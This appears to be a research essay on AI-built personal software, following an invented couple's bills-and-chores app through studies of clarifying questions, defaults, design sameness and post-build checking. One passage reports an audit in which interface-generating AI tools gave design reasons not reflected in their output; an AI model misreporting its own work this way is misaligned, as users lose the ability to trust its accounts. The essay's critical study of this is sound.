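Kim and colleagues conclude that responses depended more on the person than on the task. Differences between participants accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome the questions felt, and differences between tasks accounted for only 4%. But there were twelve participants and three tasks, and more groups will explain more variation by chance. With purely random ratings, the average shares would be:

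- participants: (12 − 1) ÷ (36 − 1) = 31%
- tasks: (3 − 1) ÷ (36 − 1) = 6%

The participants' share is therefore less impressive than it looks, and none of these tests reached statistical significance.

Three of the twelve then used Ditto for their own projects over three or four days. After three sessions, the system built a profile of how each person liked to be asked. The profiles were hardly better than the three people's pooled history at predicting whether someone would act on a mark, and one person's was slightly worse. For two of the three, the profiles were better at predicting how they would feel about seeing a mark. All three recognised themselves in their profiles and wanted a single profile for every task, with sliders to adjust it. One would use the sliders to reduce the questions whenever he wanted the system to decide.

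Three people are too few to show what most users would want, but a setting for how many questions the AI asks would be easy to add. Nadia and Rob would each need their own setting, because Rob may want no questions while Nadia wants plenty.

People's choices about the interfaces showed little sign of carrying over from one task to the next. One participant, for example, chose a weekly calendar on one page and a list of badges on another. This could be a problem for systems that learn taste from comparisons, although the study had only six pairs of choices similar enough to compare.

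### Turning design decisions into yes-or-no questions

Ditto's marks mostly concern what is on the screen. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) focuses on rules about how software behaves. The Aporia system deliberately slows programmers down, much as Shin and colleagues propose adding friction for people who vibe code websites.

Their example is an invented user called Nikos, who is building a website for reviewing papers submitted to a conference. Anyone who logs in can see everything about every paper, and he wants to restrict this. A conventional coding agent would write him a plan with a sentence somewhere in it saying that authors shouldn't see who reviewed their papers, to keep the review blind. This sounds sensible, so Nikos approves the plan. He has now accepted single-blind review, in which reviewers still know who wrote each paper.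 He may not have noticed that double-blind review, where neither side knows the other, was an option.

With Aporia, it goes like this:

1. Nikos types in his goal.
2. Aporia shows him yes-or-no questions, five at a time. One is whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. He can open it to see reasons for each answer and the relevant code.
3. The question reminds him that he wants double-blind review, so he answers yes and says so in a comment.
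4. Aporia puts the answer in the "Decision Bank", a list that he can edit at any time. He adds a decision of his own, that administrators can always see everything.
5. For each decision, Aporia writes tests, which are short programs that check whether the code does what he decided.
6. When Nikos is happy with the list, Aporia writes the code and runs the tests. He then tries the website himself, using the list as a checklist.

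But the question, like the plan, doesn't mention double-blind review. If Nikos had just clicked yes, he would have got single-blind review from Aporia too. The example works because he already knows about both kinds and the question makes him stop to think. A first-time organiser would have been better off with the options listed.

The same thing could happen to Rob if the AI asks, "Should you both see every bill?" He would probably say yes, and he might not think of sharing the rent and groceries and keeping everything else private. Kasibatla and colleagues settled on yes-or-no questions because people who tried early versions found writing their own answers too much work. Picking from three named options would take Rob hardly any longer than saying yes.

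### Whether the questions helped programmers

Kasibatla and colleagues tested Aporia with 14 people: eight students and six professional software engineers. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. One task was to restrict who could see what about a paper, as in the example, and the other was to show administrators a ranked list of eligible reviewers. Both tools used the same AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers varied the order of the tools and tasks.

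Afterwards, the participants described the rules their software followed, without looking at the code or the website. The researchers compared these descriptions with what the code did.

| Measure | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules each participant described, on average | 10.93 | 10.43 |
| Described rules that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the code that the participant left out, on average | 1.71 | 2.57 |

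The difference in contradicted rules is statistically significant, and the difference in omissions isn't.

With Aporia, participants also made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to a question as with Claude Code, which is almost bound to happen with a tool that constantly asks questions. Counting the decisions they volunteered as well, they made about three times as many. The second figure is more interesting but less certain, because the researchers had to judge what counted as a separate decision in a Claude Code chat.

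The contradicted rules are the best evidence for Aporia. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could still open the paper itself. In a household, Nadia might make the same mistake by recording what she spent on Rob's birthday present, believing the entry was private. Seven participants voiced doubts about their Claude Code design only when they had to describe it, and one said they hadn't been careful enough in approving the plan.

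However, the study measured whether people knew what their software did, not whether it suited them. Nadia could describe an equal split accurately and still think it unfair. Kasibatla and colleagues also chose tasks with many open decisions, and they don't claim the method is worthwhile for small, well-defined jobs.

Participants reported about the same workload with both tools, even though they made more decisions with Aporia. With only 14 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. There were also clear signs of poor answers. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and also decided to exclude reviewers who had mentored a paper's authors, although the website held no information about mentoring. Some participants found questions irrelevant, too detailed or too obvious, and others weren't sure which to answer first or when they had decided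 enough.

The participants rated the Decision Bank at 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the tests at 3.3. Eleven of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests, so Rob is unlikely to read any, but the AI can still use them to check its own work. Rob and Nadia could both read a list of decisions in plain English, and Nadia would learn from it what Rob had agreed to on her behalf.

### How asking can lead people back to the defaults

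Every question takes some effort, and people who run out of patience tend to accept the default. *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (Levav, Heitmann and colleagues, 2010) showed this in three field experiments with made-to-measure suits and cars. Changing only the order in which customers made their choices affected how often they took the default, and so altered the suits they designed and the cars they bought.

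*A Better Choosing Experience* (Iyengar and Agrawal, 2010) describes an experiment that Iyengar helped to run with a German car manufacturer. Buyers made eight choices, with 144 options in total. One group began with 56 interior colours and 26 exterior colours, and worked down to choices with only four options, such as the style of the gearshift. The other group made the same choices in reverse order. Those who started with the colours weighed every option carefully at first, but they soon tired and settled for the defaults, and they ended up less satisfied with their cars than the other group.

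These were real customers spending their own money. In an account quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Impulsive?*, the journalist John Tierney writes that the order made an average difference of more than €1,500 per car.

An earlier conference paper with the same title as the main study, *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), sets out the reasoning behind the experiments:

1. People work out how much they like an option when they have to choose.
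2. This uses up a limited supply of mental effort.
3. They treat the current choice as if it were nearly the last, so they spend too much effort early and have too little left for later choices.

The second step draws on a theory that self-control tires with use, like a muscle, but many psychologists now doubt that theory. If the effect on defaults has another cause, such as boredom, the practical advice would still be much the same.

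The order of the choices mattered even though customers could go back and change any of them before they finished. Nadia and Rob are also free to change the defaults, but they may be too tired of answering questions to do it, so that freedom may not make the defaults safe to accept.

A later experiment supports only part of this. Figl, Zollitsch and Lehrer (2021), in *Digital Nudging towards Acceptance of Defaults in Product Configuration*, randomly assigned 596 people to different orders. Those who started with the longest lists again took the default more often, but they found choosing easier and were more satisfied with their choices. The researchers think the easy choices at the end improved people's impression of the whole process. The effect on defaults therefore seems fairly reliable, but starting with the longest lists could either raise or lower satisfaction. A company that picked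 the order its customers liked best might be picking the one in which they decided least for themselves. If Rob says the AI's questions were painless, that may be because he stopped thinking about them.

An AI can save people effort by filling in an answer and asking them to confirm it, but they may learn less about their own preferences than if they had chosen for themselves. Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues argue in *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* (2020) that people partly work out what they like by choosing, and that what they learn from one choice influences the next. In three experiments and a field study with a carmaker, they found that this influence was weaker when people had accepted a default.

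If Rob picks a split by income from a list of options, he may start to wonder whether whoever works longer hours should do fewer chores. He is less likely to think of this if the AI has already selected "by income" and he only confirms it. It is therefore fine for the AI to state an assumption about a reminder time, but this is a poor way to settle something the couple haven't thought about yet.

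### The questions for Nadia and Rob

Kasibatla and colleagues settled on five questions at a time through trial and error, because asking more overwhelmed people and asking fewer left them waiting. Their users were programmers in a study, so a couple who want an app before dinner will probably put up with fewer questions. Three before the AI builds anything and a few more once they are using the app seems about right, though this is a guess.

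Suppose Nadia and Rob have agreed to split the bills by income and told the AI so. It could then ask them the following.

| When | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before building | Who can see each entry? | Both of you see everything; both see shared bills only; each of you decides for every entry |
| Before building | What happens to a missed chore? | It drops off the list; it carries over; it passes to the other person |
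| Before building | If your phone or tablet breaks, do you need the records back? | Yes, and a company may store them; yes, but keep the copies at home; no |
| After the first reminder | Was the evening before a good time? | Yes; earlier; no reminders, thanks |

Each question needs a way to give some other answer, and none should have an answer selected in advance.

The car buyers got tired choosing colours, so the AI should ask about colour last, if at all. Kim and colleagues' participants also disliked badly timed questions. One wondered why the system was asking something important after it had already made the relevant decision. The question about reminders can wait, because the couple will have a better opinion once they've had one. But they should agree on a rule for missed chores before either of them knows who will benefit. Once Rob has skipped the bathroom, he has an obvious reason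 to favour the rule that drops it from the list.

The table doesn't include the first screen. By the earlier estimate, a default first screen would lose the couple about 70 seconds, while discussing it would take ten minutes. Sketches would make deciding much quicker. If they each spent 15 seconds looking at three sketches, that would take 30 seconds of their combined time. But if it cut the chance of a wrong screen from 50% to 30%, it would save them only 28 seconds, about as long as they spent looking. A small mark in the corner of the finished screen, offering a calendar or a list of chores, would take almost none of their time if they ignored it.

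Nadia and Rob should answer the questions in the table separately. If Nadia sees Rob's answer before giving her own, his becomes a sort of default for her. If they disagree about missed chores, the AI should show each of them the other's answer and leave that rule out of the app until they've talked about it. Kim et al. and Kasibatla et al. both studied people working alone, so their results don't show how an AI should handle two sets of answers.

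## Accepting or rejecting what comes back

The AI will make some decisions by itself however many questions it asks first, and the couple can only catch those once the app exists. Suppose Rob opens the finished app, taps through three screens, types in the electricity bill and tells Nadia it's great. He has checked that the app works, but not whether either of them would have picked it over another version, and he probably hasn't noticed most of the choices in it.

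Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, studied what people accept at this point and how closely they look first.

### What 73 students built

The builders were graduate students in a University of Washington course about business uses of generative AI. Each made a promotional website for a different real business, such as a veterinary clinic, a fabric shop or a Saudi industrial contractor. They had to show it to someone from the business and to a potential customer, then revise it. The instructor strongly recommended Lovable, a platform that turns a description into a working website, although students could use other tools.

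The grading rubric rewarded "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics" in the same row as how well the site represented the business. The whole row was worth 2 points out of 15, so a student who ignored originality would have lost very little.

The researchers measured how alike the 73 homepages were by running a full-page screenshot of each through DINOv3, an image model that turns similar pictures into similar lists of numbers. They compared the lists for all 2,628 pairs of sites and scored each pair on a scale where identical pages get 100. The average pair scored 22.8, but a site typically scored 49 with its closest match. Two IT consultancies built by different students scored 86. Both had a dark banner, gradient accents and a similar section layout.

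They then estimated how many distinct designs the 73 sites amounted to, using a measure called the Vendi score. The version they relied on comes down to this:

effective number of designs = 1 ÷ average squared similarity

Similarity here runs from 0 to 1, and the average covers every pairing, including each site with itself. If two of three sites are identical and the third is completely different, five of the nine pairings score 1 and four score 0, so the average is 5/9 and the effective number of designs is 1.8.

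The formula gives 12.0 effective designs for the 73 homepages, compared with 21.6 effective types of business if businesses of the same type count as identical and businesses of different types as completely different. Boussioux and colleagues conclude that the designs were far less varied than the businesses.

That comparison is slightly biased against the websites, because a coffee house and a Cantonese bistro count as having nothing in common, while any two websites count as somewhat similar just for being websites. If every pair had scored exactly 22.8, the formula would already give about 15. So most of the fall from 73 to 12 comes from a general resemblance among all the sites, and only the drop from 15 to 12 comes from some sites being much more alike than others. The AI may have caused some of the general resemblance too, but the study can't show how much.

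The result also depends on how much of the page the model is given. The effective number rises to 24.2 when the model gets only the part of each homepage visible before scrolling. The researchers caution that scores from different crops aren't strictly comparable, but the sites seem to differ more at the top than further down.

The analysis also shows the sameness more concretely. One grouping method sorted 64 of the 73 sites into six styles, though other settings gave between three and twelve. The most common style, a banner above a grid of uniform cards, covered 21 sites, including those of two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card rewards app. Half of the sites used Inter for body text, the font Anthropic named as Claude's habit.

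Shin and colleagues had warned about this kind of convergence without measuring it, so the figures are useful. But nobody built the same 73 websites without AI for comparison, so AI may not explain all of the similarity. The students shared a genre, lectures, examples and a rubric, and some pasted the assignment's text into their prompts. Small-business websites also tend to resemble each other anyway. The researchers plan to compare the sites with ones built by agencies and template services. They haven't yet tested whether DINOv3's similarity scores match people's judgements, so a score of 49 doesn't mean that a person would find two sites half the same.

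### How the students reviewed their sites

Some students recorded their first building session and talked through it as they worked. Nine recordings were usable, about eight hours in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the first round of labelling what the students did each second and what they said. People were still checking those labels when the paper appeared, so the percentages are provisional.

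Students didn't always type what they had just said they wanted. Boussioux and colleagues could compare speech with typing for eight prompts from six people, who voiced 38 intentions and typed 27 of them. The other 11 (29%) never reached the AI, including an instruction not to use AI-generated images. Rob could easily do the same if he told Nadia he doesn't want an app that nags, then typed a request that only mentions bills.

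When a result came back, the students mostly judged whether it worked (185 of 440 spoken verdicts) or how it looked (154). Only 15 verdicts (3.4%) concerned originality, a figure the researchers emphasise because the rubric asked for originality. For personalised software, it is more worrying that only 64 verdicts (about 15%) concerned whether the site suited the business, since that is the category closest to fit.

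In 14 of the 54 rounds of prompting and reviewing (26%), the student gave no spoken verdict. Some of these students may have looked carefully and said nothing. Students talked for 71% of the first tenth of a session but only 36% of the last tenth, so they evidently got tired of thinking aloud. Still, when they inspected a page, they typically looked for nine seconds before doing something else.

The students also let through faults they had noticed. They pointed out 92 problems and never followed up on 34 of them with a positive comment, which suggests that many of those 34 remained. A typical remark was "We will leave it for now", and such remarks became more common late in the sessions. Early prompts described the site and supplied its content, while later ones mostly asked for small adjustments, such as making it more "modern" or "inviting".

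The researchers saw hasty review and similar sites in the same class, but this doesn't establish that the hasty review made the sites alike. They say a proper test would have to change how people review and see whether the designs change too.

### Feeling in charge of a common design

In a survey, 58 of the student builders rated who had led the work, with 100 meaning entirely themselves. The average was 67. They rated their satisfaction with the AI at 6.4 out of 7 and the quality of their own sites at 6.1.

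Boussioux and colleagues then checked whether the students who felt most in charge had made the most unusual sites. The correlation was +0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to +0.32), so a strong link is unlikely, though a modest one is possible. Satisfaction and perceived quality predicted how unusual a site was no better.

The researchers call it "authored ignorance" when someone feels like the author of a design but can't see that it is generic, because that would require seeing what everybody else got. However long a student looks at their own site, they see only that it looks professional and does what they asked. Only the platform has access to all the sites, so the researchers suggest that it show users how many similar layouts it produced that week.

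The idea is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. Students reported who had been in charge, but weren't asked whether they thought their sites were original, so the survey can't show that anybody was mistaken. Students wrote about avoiding a generic look in 48 of 78 essays, but those essays were graded. Authorship and distinctiveness also needn't go together. A student who considers ten layouts for a barber's site and picks the card grid has made the choice, but the design is still common, so the correlation could be close to zero even if every student answered accurately.

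The study also measured distinctiveness, which matters more for a public website than for a household's app. A restaurant wants people to remember it, but nobody will compare Nadia and Rob's app with the neighbours', so they lose nothing if the two are identical.

The study's evidence on fit comes mostly from feedback that students collected. The owner of a coffee house wanted the opening hours and address at the top, because answering those questions by phone took too much time. One customer found that the shopping cart couldn't be edited. In 65 accounts of such feedback, nobody asked for a site to look less like other sites. Boussioux and colleagues take this as a sign that the market won't correct the sameness, since owners and customers also see only one site. The lack of such requests also suggests that the owners cared more about other things. One pizza restaurant adopted its student's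 site as its official one.

Rob does have a problem similar to authored ignorance, though. He can't judge fit by looking at one version. He needs to see two or three other versions of his own app, which the AI can make in a few minutes, rather than thousands of other people's apps. He also needs Nadia to use the app before he calls it finished, since the owners and customers noticed things the students had missed.

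### Why people keep what they are given

Even when people know there are other options, they often stay with the one already selected. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who got an option unless they opted out with people who got it only if they opted in. For yes-or-no choices, selecting the option in advance raised the share who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points on average. If 40% of couples would switch on an equal split themselves, an effect of that size would mean 67% would keep it if the app had already switched it on.

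The effect of defaults varies greatly in size. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were inconclusive and two were negative. Defaults had more influence on purchases than on most other decisions, and perhaps less on environmental decisions.

Researchers usually give three explanations for the effect of defaults. People may take a default as a recommendation (endorsement), treat it as something they already have and compare everything else with it (endowment), or not want the bother of changing it (ease). Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each explanation was likely to apply in each study. Defaults worked better where endorsement or endowment was stronger, but ease made no detectable difference.

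This casts doubt on the usual reassurance that anyone can change AI-built software with one sentence, which only addresses how easy the change is. Rob may still take the AI's design as expert advice, much as people over-rely on other automated systems, and the design is already running on his phone when he first judges it. The finding about ease is shaky, because the studies seldom varied how hard it was to switch and the raters' scores were rough. But it would be a mistake to assume that people will change a default just because doing so is easy.

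Rob is also in a worse position than people in a typical default experiment, who can see the choice, for example as a box already ticked. An app doesn't usually have a ticked box beside its rule for missed chores, so the 27 points can't be carried over to decisions the user never sees.

Deciding slowly seems to make people less likely to be swayed by a default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments and an analysis that added four pilot studies. Defaults had a bigger advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. If this holds for apps, defaults are most likely to sway quick verdicts like Rob's, which he reached after three screens.

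A first look may also favour ordinary designs. *Gut liking for the ordinary* (Landwehr, Labroo and Herrmann, 2011) found that typical but complex car designs are surprisingly easy to take in, which gives people a good gut feeling about the cars, and that such cars sell better. But this preference can reverse. *Product Design for the Long Run* (Landwehr, Wentzel and Herrmann, 2013) found that people who had seen car designs only a little preferred the typical ones, while those who had seen them more preferred the unusual ones. Sales data and an experiment that varied both typicality and exposure showed a similar pattern.

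AI defaults tend to be typical designs. Boussioux and colleagues connect this with the hasty reviews they recorded, noting that the builder accepts a site on first sight but the business then has it for years. Nadia and Rob are in the same position, and they'll look at their app far more often than most owners look at their websites.

However, people mostly look at the outside of a car, whereas they use an app to get something done. A familiar layout could keep saving Nadia time long after she has got bored of it. The car studies are a reason to wait before judging the colours and general look, but not a reason to ask for a strange menu.

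People are also bad at predicting what they'll get tired of. *Buying Beauty for the Long Run* (Buechel and Townsend, 2018) found that consumers overestimate how irritating intense colours and patterns will become with repeated exposure, and so avoid them in things they'll have for a long time. Rob, who would have liked a brighter screen, shouldn't settle for muted greens just because he expects bright colours to annoy him by March. The finding probably doesn't apply to Nadia's dislike of red debts. She may be bothered by the daily reminder that somebody owes money, and a paler red wouldn't change that.

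### How a small change can make the rest acceptable

Rob may be happier with the whole app after changing one small thing. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found a similar effect in forecasting. Participants predicted how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

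In the first experiment, 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. The second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the allowed adjustment.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 points | 68% |
| 5 points | 71% |
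| 10 points | 71% |

Letting people change a forecast by up to 2 points had nearly the same effect as letting them change it by up to 10. The model's forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average, so 2 points gave people hardly any control, and most didn't use all of it.

The third experiment assigned people a method for making ten forecasts and then asked how satisfied they were. Those who could adjust the model within 10 points were about as satisfied as those who could change it freely, and both groups were more satisfied than people who couldn't change it at all. Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to make adjustments, 30% chose to use the model with no changes, compared with 12% of the others.

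In that second round, people who relied on their own judgement were off by 24.5 points on average, against 18.2 for those who used the model alone. A little control therefore led people to a better forecasting method, and Dietvorst and colleagues recommend this use of control to managers for that reason.

It's less reassuring for the bills app. The model was better at predicting a student's rank on a test, which is a fact, but whether a first screen suits Nadia and Rob depends on them. If Rob changes the greens to blue and then feels good about the app as a whole, his satisfaction is very weak evidence about the chore rules, which he hasn't looked at. Changing the colour may even make him less likely to look at them.

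We can only guess whether the results of forecasting experiments apply to apps, but other findings support the same conclusion. In Franke and colleagues' experiment, students who only copied a T-shirt design still valued the result as their own. The students who built websites mostly made minor adjustments in their later prompts, and felt largely in charge afterwards. People seem to need only a little involvement to feel that something is theirs, so that feeling is a poor test of whether they have reviewed it properly.

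### A checking procedure for the bills app

A reasonable check for Nadia and Rob has four steps:

1. They ask the AI to list the choices it made that they hadn't specified.
2. They look at alternatives for the choices that matter to them.
3. They use the app for a week.
4. They judge it again, separately at first and then together.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for the individual steps varies a lot.

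**Listing the choices.** Suppose the AI's list includes this line: "I set your shares at two-thirds and one-third, using the incomes you entered today." Nadia and Rob asked for a split by income and got one, but the shares will never change. If Rob gets a big raise next spring, he'll still pay a third. He could use the app for months without noticing, because fixed shares look the same on the screen as shares that update, but he can learn this from the list on the first evening.

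The best support for this step comes from the Aporia study, in which programmers with an explicit list of decisions misdescribed their software less often than those without one. But the programmers with a list had built it themselves by answering questions before the AI wrote any code. The study didn't test a list that the AI writes afterwards, which is much easier to skim.

To make skimming harder, each member of the couple can write down from memory, before reading the list, who can see which entries, how the app splits a bill and what happens to a missed chore. In the same study, Kasibatla and colleagues had programmers do something similar and asked how confident they were before and after. Programmers who were confident beforehand tended to stay confident with Aporia (correlation 0.70). With Claude Code the correlation was only 0.26, too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small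 group.

An AI's description of its own work can also be wrong. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of five tools that generate interfaces. Over a quarter of the design reasons the tools gave users weren't reflected in the interface. So if the list describes personal entries as private, Nadia should add one and check whether it appears on Rob's phone.

**Viewing alternatives** is the step with the most direct evidence. Chen and colleagues had 24 product managers and designers from one software company try two tools. One turned a typed request straight into a polished design. The other had people fill in a form, showed them a range of possible designs, and then drew rough versions of the one they picked. Participants rated the tools' ways of working separately from their other features, and rated seeing a range first as better for challenging their assumptions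 and revealing possibilities they would have overlooked. These were professionals designing new products, so a couple with a bills app may benefit less. Boussioux and colleagues also recommend showing several designs at once, and cite earlier research in which designers who worked on alternatives in parallel explored more varied ideas and became more confident in their own ability.

The alternatives have to differ in a way that matters. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that a language model asked repeatedly for ideas tends to return slight variations on one idea. If Rob asks for "three more versions", he may get the same screen in three shades of green. He'll do better to ask for one version that opens on today's chores, one that opens on a calendar and one that opens on the month's bills. The professionals also found it hard to compare ideas that each spanned several screens, so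 Nadia and Rob should compare one screen or one rule at a time.

**Using it for a week.** The evidence for this is indirect. The car studies suggest that liking changes as people see more of a design, and Buechel and Townsend's research suggests that people can't predict the change well. Neither gives a reason to choose seven days in particular. A week is just long enough for most daily annoyances to turn up and short enough that the couple might do it.

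A week is also too short to catch things that happen rarely. Rent is due once a month, the first missed chore might not happen for a fortnight, and the couple might not replace the tablet for years. They can test some of these early by entering a chore that was due yesterday and leaving it undone, adding a £1 bill due tomorrow to see the reminder, and opening the app on a different device to see whether their records are there.

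**Judging again.** Taking longer over a decision seems to weaken the influence of a default, which is some support for judging the design a second time. But White et al. studied how long people took to decide, which is rather different from living with an app for a week. By the end of that week, Nadia and Rob are also used to the AI's design, so if they ask themselves whether they're happy with it, the endowment effect will bias them towards yes.

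For one or two important choices, users could instead swap in an alternative for a second week and then pick between the two. This comes closer to measuring how well a design suits them, since they'll have tried both. But the version they used last will be fresher in their minds, and nobody has shown that the swap cancels out the default's advantage.

They should write down their verdicts before discussing them, because Rob asked for the app and has more reason to defend it. What they did during the week may be more informative than how they feel about the app. If Nadia texted Rob about the bins three times without opening the app, the chores page isn't working for her, even if she says it's fine.

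Two weeks of trials for all fifteen decisions would take more than half a year, so most of them should get no trial at all. The couple can read the whole list in a few minutes, look at alternatives for three or four entries, and swap only the one they disagree about. An invented outcome might look like this:

| Choice on the AI's list | On the first evening | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Shares fixed from today's incomes | Neither had noticed | The app asks about their incomes every January |
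| First screen shows who owes what | Rob liked it | The app opens on today's chores, which Nadia preferred after a week of each |
| Debts in red | Rob liked it and Nadia said nothing | Plain black, at Nadia's request |
| Muted greens | Rob found them dull | Unchanged, because he has stopped noticing them |

Rob still hasn't really chosen the greens. He saw a brighter version, used the dull one for a week and found he didn't care enough to switch, which is probably enough judgement for a background colour.

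## Changing the software after accepting it

After the check, most of the choices in Nadia and Rob's app are still the AI's. A defender of accepting them can reply that this hardly matters, because the couple can change any of them later with one sentence. A wrong default does harm only until they change it, so even a bad first version does little harm if they act promptly. They'll also choose better once they've lived with the app. They can even regain authorship, because after two years of alterations many of the choices that shape the app will be theirs. *Malleable software* (Litt, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) quotes Stewart Brand's remark that "age plus adaptivity" is what makes people come to love a building.

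The reply doesn't cover harm that has already happened. Suppose Rob had paid half the bills for a year before the couple agreed to split them by income. The new rule would save him £300 a month from then on, but they would need a separate, more awkward conversation about the £3,600 he had already overpaid.

For everything else, the couple have to notice a problem and bother to ask for a change. The AI then has to make that change without disturbing the rest of the app, and the change has to last.

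### Whether people bother

People could adjust their software long before AI could write code, but many didn't. Mackay (1991), in *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, studied 51 staff at Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, over four months. They ranged from secretaries to systems programmers and could change their fonts, menus, keys and window layouts without writing code. Mackay went through their customisation files with them and asked why they had made or avoided each change.

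Lack of time discouraged 63% of the users studied from changing their software, and 33% found the changes they wanted too hard to make. Those who cited lack of time often meant that they wouldn't risk starting a change without knowing how long it would take. One manager noticed that her staff adapted to the software by writing themselves cheat sheets instead of changing it. Users did make changes when they noticed they were repeating the same steps (43%), when an update altered how the software worked (43%) or when something became too annoying (41%).

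Mackay also found that people were most likely to customise software when they first learned it, which is when they know least about what they need. Everyone who customised anything did so partly to keep working as before, for example by making a new program behave like the old one. This is a problem for the reply, because Nadia and Rob would be protecting habits they formed around the AI's defaults.

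People can change AI-personalised software more easily than the Unix users Mackay studied in 1991 could change theirs, which should make them more likely to do it. *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) describes a field study of Microsoft Word in which most participants customised the interface once they had an easy way to do it. But Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that defaults have less influence when they're easier to change. *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (Sreedhar, Kaul and Chilton, 2026) also reports that a follow-up to Mackay's research two decades later found the same barriers.

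Sreedhar and colleagues then studied what people do when customising takes only a conversation. Eight people used an AI email assistant as their main inbox for three days. On the first day they saw some example features, then described one of their own for the AI to build. All eight got a feature that they said they used. The next day, six of them extended or corrected it, one asked for a different feature and one was happy as things were. One man's feature collected his financial newsletters in a display like a trading terminal. After using it, he asked for filters by stock ticker and region. This fits the prediction in the reply that people will use the software, find out what's missing and ask for it.

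The researchers contrast these results with the older finding that people rarely customise software, but the contrast is premature. They asked every participant to build something, returned the next day to ask what needed changing, and used another coding tool to fix builds that stalled. Nadia and Rob won't have a researcher asking them what needs changing.

The features people asked for are more informative, because each closely resembled one of the examples. Similarly, 39% of Mackay's participants had customised something after seeing a "neat" idea, and all of them had borrowed files from colleagues. A couple who have only ever seen one bills app may have few ideas for changing it, so half an hour with a friend's app could help them more than a page of settings.

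On this evidence, the reply works well for faults that keep irritating people, such as a reminder at a bad time, but badly for a default that fits poorly without irritating anyone, such as an equal split that the lower earner has got used to. Mackay recommends giving people occasions to reflect on how they use their software. Nadia and Rob's app already asks about their incomes every January, and they could go through the AI's list of choices on the same evening.

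### Dozens of small corrections

Even people who notice faults may give up if there are too many. In *Vibe coding personal apps in mid-2026*, Francis Irving (2026) describes making three phone apps for himself in about a month, mostly with Claude. One stores restaurant recommendations, one helps him remember faces and one plays music. Each needed "dozens and dozens" of corrections. When he noticed a fault while using the apps during the day, he wrote it in a to-do file, then checked it after the AI had dealt with it.

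A correction like this usually saves more time than it takes. If an awkward button wastes five seconds of Nadia's time a day, and she needs two minutes to describe the problem and check the fix, she breaks even after 24 days. If one request in ten also breaks something that takes half an hour to fix, the average request takes five minutes instead of two, and she breaks even after 60 days.

Irving reduced this risk by having Claude build a tool that takes a screenshot of every page and shows which pixels differ after a change. He reports that the AI generally did what he asked without breaking anything else. It also rewrote much of the code twice, and every page looked exactly the same afterwards. So the fear that a small request will alter the whole app may be out of date, at least for people with such checks.

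But screenshots show only how an app looks. When Irving first tried a new feature for reordering lists, it deleted the list and everything in it. The AI helped him recover the data. Rob should therefore ask for a copy of the household's records before every change, however small.

Irving once managed a team of front-end developers, and he doubts that many people would go through all the feedback an app needs. Although he must have made many design decisions, he writes that he doesn't "truly feel like" he owns the product, because he hasn't examined the code closely. He was considering whether other people could use his apps, and they would expect him to vouch for the code, whereas Rob only has to answer to Nadia.

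### Making small changes without the AI

Typing a request to an AI, waiting and checking the result is a clumsy way to make some text slightly larger. Litt and colleagues, who wrote their essay for Ink & Switch, count this among the reasons why AI that writes code won't make software malleable by itself. Even if everyone could write and edit code perfectly, they argue, people would still need ways to do the following:

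- alter the programs they already use, instead of making new ones that stand apart
- combine AI-made tools so that they work on the same data
- make precise changes directly, without going through an AI for the tiniest adjustment

They compare using an AI coding tool with today's software to bringing a talented sous chef to a food court. The chef can't do much for people who buy finished meals from a menu. Rob is better off than most because he has the code of his own app. But he can't change his bank's app, and the chores won't appear in the calendar Nadia already uses unless somebody connects it to Rob's app.

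Litt and colleagues propose three design patterns, starting with a "gentle slope from user to creator". The idea, which they take from a 1990 paper by Allan MacLean and others, is that each small increase in what people can change should require only a small increase in skill. In a spreadsheet, for example, someone can begin by typing a number into a cell, later adjust a formula, and eventually build a sheet of their own, all in the same program. HyperCard, a Mac program from the 1980s, had five explicit levels, from just reading to writing full programs.

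An invented slope for the bills app might look like this:

| What Nadia wants | What she does |
|---|---|
| Larger text | Pinches the screen |
| Chores above bills | Drags the list upwards |
| A reminder at eight instead of six | Taps the time and picks another |
| A different rule for missed chores | Edits a sentence in plain English |
| A way to pause all chores during a holiday | Asks the AI |

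Only the last change requires her to ask for new software, so she can change most of what bothers her without going through Rob.

The second pattern is to build general tools that share data, instead of self-contained apps. Litt and colleagues compare many apps to an avocado slicer, which does one job, and would prefer tools more like a knife. The third pattern is communal creation, in which a family or workplace maintains its software together and only some members need technical skill.

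Most of their own evidence comes from using Patchwork, a malleable environment they built and used to write the essay. When the draft grew too long, one of them used AI to make a word counter for its sections in a few minutes, and a co-author later installed it from a link. They also built a tool for tracking feedback requests, which hardly anyone used, but it had taken little work and they could ignore it. They are software researchers, so their experience doesn't show that a gentle slope would turn Nadia into a creator. They also say they haven't settled who should decide about a shared tool, or when people should make separate versions.

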